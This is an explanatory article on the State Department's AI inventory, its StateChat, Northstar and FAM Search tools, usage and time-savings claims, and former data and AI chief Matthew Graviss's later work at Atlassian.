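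The State Department removed nine items from its public list of AI uses about a week after OMB published draft guidance telling agencies to keep retired uses on their lists and mark them as no longer in use. FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory* reported that the deletions included a behavioural analytics pilot, tools for analysing media coverage, and a forecasting pilot that the department had already shut down. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

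Several of the nine deleted entries were duplicates, so removing them was plainly tidying up. One, on software that reads cables, also appeared under another office, and the State Department (2025) inventory still listed a use matching that description. Deleting the forecasting pilot is harder to excuse, because OMB wanted the public to be able to see retired projects of that kind. OMB's guidance was still a draft, so the department broke no rule, but it removed part of the public record of its AI just as Graviss was promising transparency.

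GAO checked the list of systems but did not test the systems. The department's own test results would reveal more. Dillon Bergin has filed a Freedom of Information Act request for all the department's trust and safety assessments and internal audits of its AI programs, and MuckRock's *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs* shows that the department acknowledged the request. Those records could show whether the reviewers ever turned down something Graviss's office wanted.

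## Giving staff AI tools, leaving government and work since 2025

Graviss's third position was that an agency should give its staff secure AI tools early and let them work out what the tools are good for. On 28 June 2024, on stage at the State Department with Blinken, he said the department's philosophy was to "get it out, make sure it's secure, let people learn, explore". He said the best uses would "inevitably" rise to the top, and his office would then quickly make them available to everyone else.

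He argued that in a workforce of 80,000, "not all the ideas have to come from the stage". He liked to tell embassies that every post has somebody who can play the guitar, although it is in nobody's job description, and, likewise, somebody who is already trying out AI without being an expert. If that person finds a good use and doesn't share it, nobody else benefits.

The department had to organise the search for good uses, so "inevitably" was too optimistic. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), which Owen Ambur has transcribed with ChatGPT for a public collection of strategic plans, describes a process called Thunderdome. Staff collected users' requests, narrowed them down and let users vote. The first round drew on about 800 survey responses and 22 interviews with heavy users, and ended in a six-month plan for the ten most requested features. Popular features may still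 do little for the quality of users' work.

### Small pilots and open access

Seven months earlier, Graviss had told the Senate that the department started with small pilots and scaled up the ones that worked. In those projects, his Center for Analytics usually picked the problem first. The center ran twelve campaigns before StateChat, according to the playbook, and one used generative AI to digitise, translate and extract data from more than 115,000 documents. The department says that campaign saved 76,500 hours, or about 40 minutes per document.

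The Center released StateChat as a general-purpose tool, so users now chose which problems to apply it to. This made results harder to measure, because no one had defined a task whose documents could be counted. In FedScoop's *The Department of State's pilot project approach to AI adoption*, senior IT leaders at the department warned that too much attention to chatbots could overshadow other practical applications.

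In other respects it continued the same plan. The department had already promised staff broad access in its November 2023 Enterprise AI Strategy, and it let people into StateChat in stages, starting with about 150 testers. Its advice to other agencies is also more cautious than "get it out" suggests. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that the department recommends two to three years of groundwork on data and AI strategy, then two rounds of testing of four to six months each, before a launch. Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) adds that agencies should still begin with small pilots and scale the ones that show value.

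### StateChat, Northstar, FAM Search and AI.State

StateChat works much like ChatGPT but runs inside the department's own systems, so staff can use it with sensitive but unclassified information. They use it to draft emails, translate documents and brainstorm, according to FedScoop's *State Department's top data and AI official departs*. In the first version, each user could have only one conversation, which the system deleted after 24 hours, and an uploaded document took hours to process. The tool also had no connection to the department's data. Testers immediately showed that they needed document uploads and access to that data, which supports Graviss's belief in learning from users and his older argument that AI depends on good data.

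Northstar, which the department launched in the spring of 2024, monitors the news. Blinken said it could take in a million articles a day from about 200 countries in more than 100 languages, then translate and summarise them. It serves public diplomacy officers, who deal with the press and public abroad. Graviss wanted the officers to use the time they saved to call reporters, find out why they had written an article, and perhaps shape the next one.

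FAM Search answers questions about the Foreign Affairs Manual and Handbook, the department's rulebook. It has the narrowest purpose of the three tools, and its answers are probably the easiest to check because users can look up the rules themselves. The department has since built it into StateChat, where it runs in the background.

AI.State is an internal website that opened on the day of the event. It brings together the department's AI tools, training videos, a library of prompts and examples of how colleagues use the tools. Some of the material was very basic. According to MeriTalk, it included a video on how to start a ChatGPT account. The department's guidance allowed some uses of public tools.

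### A new officer and thirty cables

The main example at the event was a diplomat taking over a colleague's work. Foreign Service officers change posts every few years, and an officer who has covered, say, energy in one country may leave behind 30 to 50 cables on the subject. The new officer needs to know what the host government wants from the United States, who the key people are, and where the two countries could work together. The day before, Blinken had watched a demonstration in his office in which the software took one or two prompts and roughly five seconds to produce a coherent briefing from about 30 cables. He thought reading the cables and combining the notes would have taken days, perhaps weeks.

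That estimate is generous. Reading 30 cables at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, so an officer would more plausibly save a day or two. The five seconds probably exclude the time needed to load the cables, and certainly exclude the time needed to check the answer. A newcomer would struggle to notice that a summary omits an important official or presents an old position as current. StateChat also cannot take classified cables, which may well contain the most candid reports on the host government.

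The example is still a good one, because a new officer can read the summary first, then check it against the five or six cables that matter most. Graviss, unlike Blinken, added that this works only if the departing officer leaves "a structured set of data", for example on a shared site. If the cables are scattered or missing, the software has nothing to summarise. Nextgov/FCW's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024) described the cable summaries as a pilot, so many of the officers moving that summer may not have had them yet.

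### Security, bias and jobs

Before the event, red teamers testing StateChat had been able to see other people's prompts and information that should have been closed to them, according to Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer. Such a flaw could do harm because State Department prompts may contain draft cables or contacts' names. Federal News Network quotes Fletcher as saying "we fixed it".

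The testers found the problem while the tool had few users, which supports Graviss's approach as he practised it. The discovery would be evidence against reading "get it out" as an instruction to release first and secure later. Fletcher's staff took about a year to get StateChat authorised at the highest federal security level for unclassified systems. During the second round of testing, it ran on a conditional authorisation while it grew to 8,000 users, so the department accepted some risk to move faster.

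Graviss gave a weaker answer on bias. He called responsible use a "team sport" in which every employee had to use the technology the right way, with help from a responsible AI team. But employees see only their own results. If Northstar summarised articles in one language less accurately than in another, a single user would probably not notice, whereas a reviewer comparing hundreds of summaries could. The department did more than he suggested. Independent testers assessed StateChat for fairness, reliability and privacy before its launch.

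Blinken himself raised the fear of job losses, joking about a future meeting with a chatbot on stage and nobody else in the room. He promised that AI would complement diplomats and could not replace their contacts, expertise and humanity. Graviss agreed that the time saved should go to higher-value work. But neither man could bind whoever later set the department's budget, who might treat time saved on drafting as a reason to employ fewer people rather than a chance to meet more foreign officials.

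### Reading the staff's prompts

Graviss was enthusiastic about analysing the "tens of thousands of prompts" that staff typed into StateChat. His team could see how the most skilled users worked and turn their methods into training for everyone else. Some employees may have found this less appealing, but it was how he meant to find good uses of the tool, and it is more reliable than waiting for busy diplomats to report them.

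It also means that the department observes what its staff ask. Fletcher said her teams looked at prompts to see "if somebody's up to no good", whether an employee or an intruder posing as one. Such monitoring is normal on a government network and necessary on one that holds sensitive information, but people experiment less freely when they know that someone may read their attempts. An officer might hesitate to ask a basic question about a country they are supposed to know, or to test an argument against current policy. Graviss did not say on stage whether his team removed names before studying the prompts. Removing them for the training work, and leaving identified records to the security staff, would have addressed most of this concern.

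### Users and time saved

After the 150 early testers and the 8,000 in the second round, StateChat grew from 12,000 to 23,000 users in its first three months of full operation. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users, over three quarters of the workforce, although the count doesn't distinguish daily users from people who tried it once. MeriTalk (2026) reports that staff at 98 percent of diplomatic posts had adopted it.

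The time savings are much less certain. In 2024 they were mostly forecasts by senior officials promoting the tools. Elizabeth Allen, the under secretary for public diplomacy, estimated that Northstar could save her officers 180,000 hours over the following year. Uzra Zeya, the under secretary for human rights, described savings from a research assistant that her staff used for their reports, but two news outlets understood her differently. Federal News Network reported that the tool saved 52,000 hours a year. MeriTalk took that figure to be the total time spent on research, which the tool cut by a third, or about 17,000 hours.

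The department surveyed StateChat's users in August and September 2025, after a year of full operation. Of the 3,700 employees who began the survey, 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Smith reports that 90 percent of regular users said the tool saved them time, with an average saving of 1.6 hours per week per task, and 96 percent would recommend it. Those who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the effort of checking them, and poor connections to the systems they already used.

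These are people's own estimates, and nobody timed the same work with and without StateChat. Employees also chose whether to take part, so people who liked the tool were probably overrepresented. The department cautioned that the results do not support statistical conclusions about its staff as a whole.

The General Services Administration's Technology Modernization Fund, which put $18.2 million into the department's AI tools, has been less careful. The Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that users save an average of two hours a week, that the most common uses save a total of 20,000 hours a week, and that the tool should save nearly two million hours in 2026, worth $94 million. At 20,000 hours a week, the most common uses would save only about one million hours a year. Less common uses and new users might account for the rest, but the Fund does not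 show its calculation.

Saving two hours a week is at least believable. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which AI users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, or just over two hours in a 40-hour week. If the lower total of one million hours is right, the savings would be worth about $49 million at the Fund's own rate, well above its investment.

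The same article also argues that staff can already get such gains without expensive custom software by using tools the department has, including Google's assistant Gemini on one of its networks. The best reply is that StateChat's security clearance lets staff use it with cables and internal reports, the material diplomats most need help with.

### Departure and the department since 2025

Graviss resigned in February 2025, according to GovCon Wire, a few weeks after the change of administration. FedScoop's report of his departure gives no reason. In a farewell post on LinkedIn, he wrote that he was most grateful for "playing a small role in transforming the culture" of the department. Amy Ritualo became acting Chief Data and AI Officer and was still in that role in July 2026.

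The office he left has kept much of his programme. It replaced the separate data and AI strategies with a combined one in 2025, and the Center for Analytics still runs StateChat. But the Center is now part of the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, which may have weakened a useful check, because Graviss's 2024 plan required both the Center and the Bureau to approve any new AI product.

The department has also given StateChat more sensitive work. In June 2025, Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025) reported that StateChat would help choose the members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, which decide on promotions. It would not judge the candidates, but the choice of board members can affect careers, and bias in that choice would be harder to spot than a badly drafted email.

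On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 then powered the department's StateChat chatbot, so the department replaced the model at short notice with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that employees who had built their own assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them.

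Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Users would therefore have to supply any information about later events, such as the US election of November 2024. The shared platform let the department change the model and keep the chatbot, but staff who had followed the advice to explore and build had about a week to adapt.

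Fletcher said in 2024 that staff had to complete training before using any new AI tool. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026) reports that roughly 55,000 had been trained, about 7,000 fewer than the users counted that June. Either the department relaxed the rule or it counts the two groups differently.

The title Chief Data and AI Officer may change. In October 2026 a cable ordered staff to replace "AI" with President Trump's term "super intelligence" in official communications, including titles, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The order exempts legal language and historical records, so records of Graviss's tenure should keep his original title.

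### Atlassian

Graviss had joined Atlassian as its chief technology officer for the public sector by 11 March 2025, according to GW Engineering's *Public Sector Tech Leader Matthew Graviss Joins Atlassian as CTO* (2025). Atlassian sells software for planning projects, tracking tasks and sharing documents, and its customers include government agencies.

Since then he has mainly argued that agencies should build AI into the software their employees already use. He made this argument in a 2026 interview for Fed Gov Today's *Beyond Code Assist*. Many agencies began by giving staff an approved chatbot, as he had done. A separate chatbot is useful, but people have to copy information into it from the program they work in and then copy the answer back. With an assistant inside that program, they don't have to do this copying.

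He applies the same reasoning to software development. Coding assistants get most of the attention, but developers also spend much of their time attending meetings, working out what users need, designing and testing. Graviss thinks specialised AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, could help at each of these stages. He also wants agencies to link each developer's tasks to the goals in their strategies, so that faster work advances those goals.

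The argument builds on what happened with StateChat. Weak connections to existing systems were one of the main complaints in the 2025 survey, and the department now plans to have several AI agents work together on complex tasks. But built-in AI also creates a problem that he had to manage in government. An agency's reviewers can test and monitor a chatbot as a single system, but with AI in twenty products they have to review each one separately, along with its supplier and its access to data.

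Graviss now speaks for Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI built in and profits if agencies take his advice. Atlassian and Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, sponsored the interview. His experience at the State Department makes him worth listening to on how officials use these tools, but before paying for a built-in assistant, an agency should test it against the chatbot it already has.
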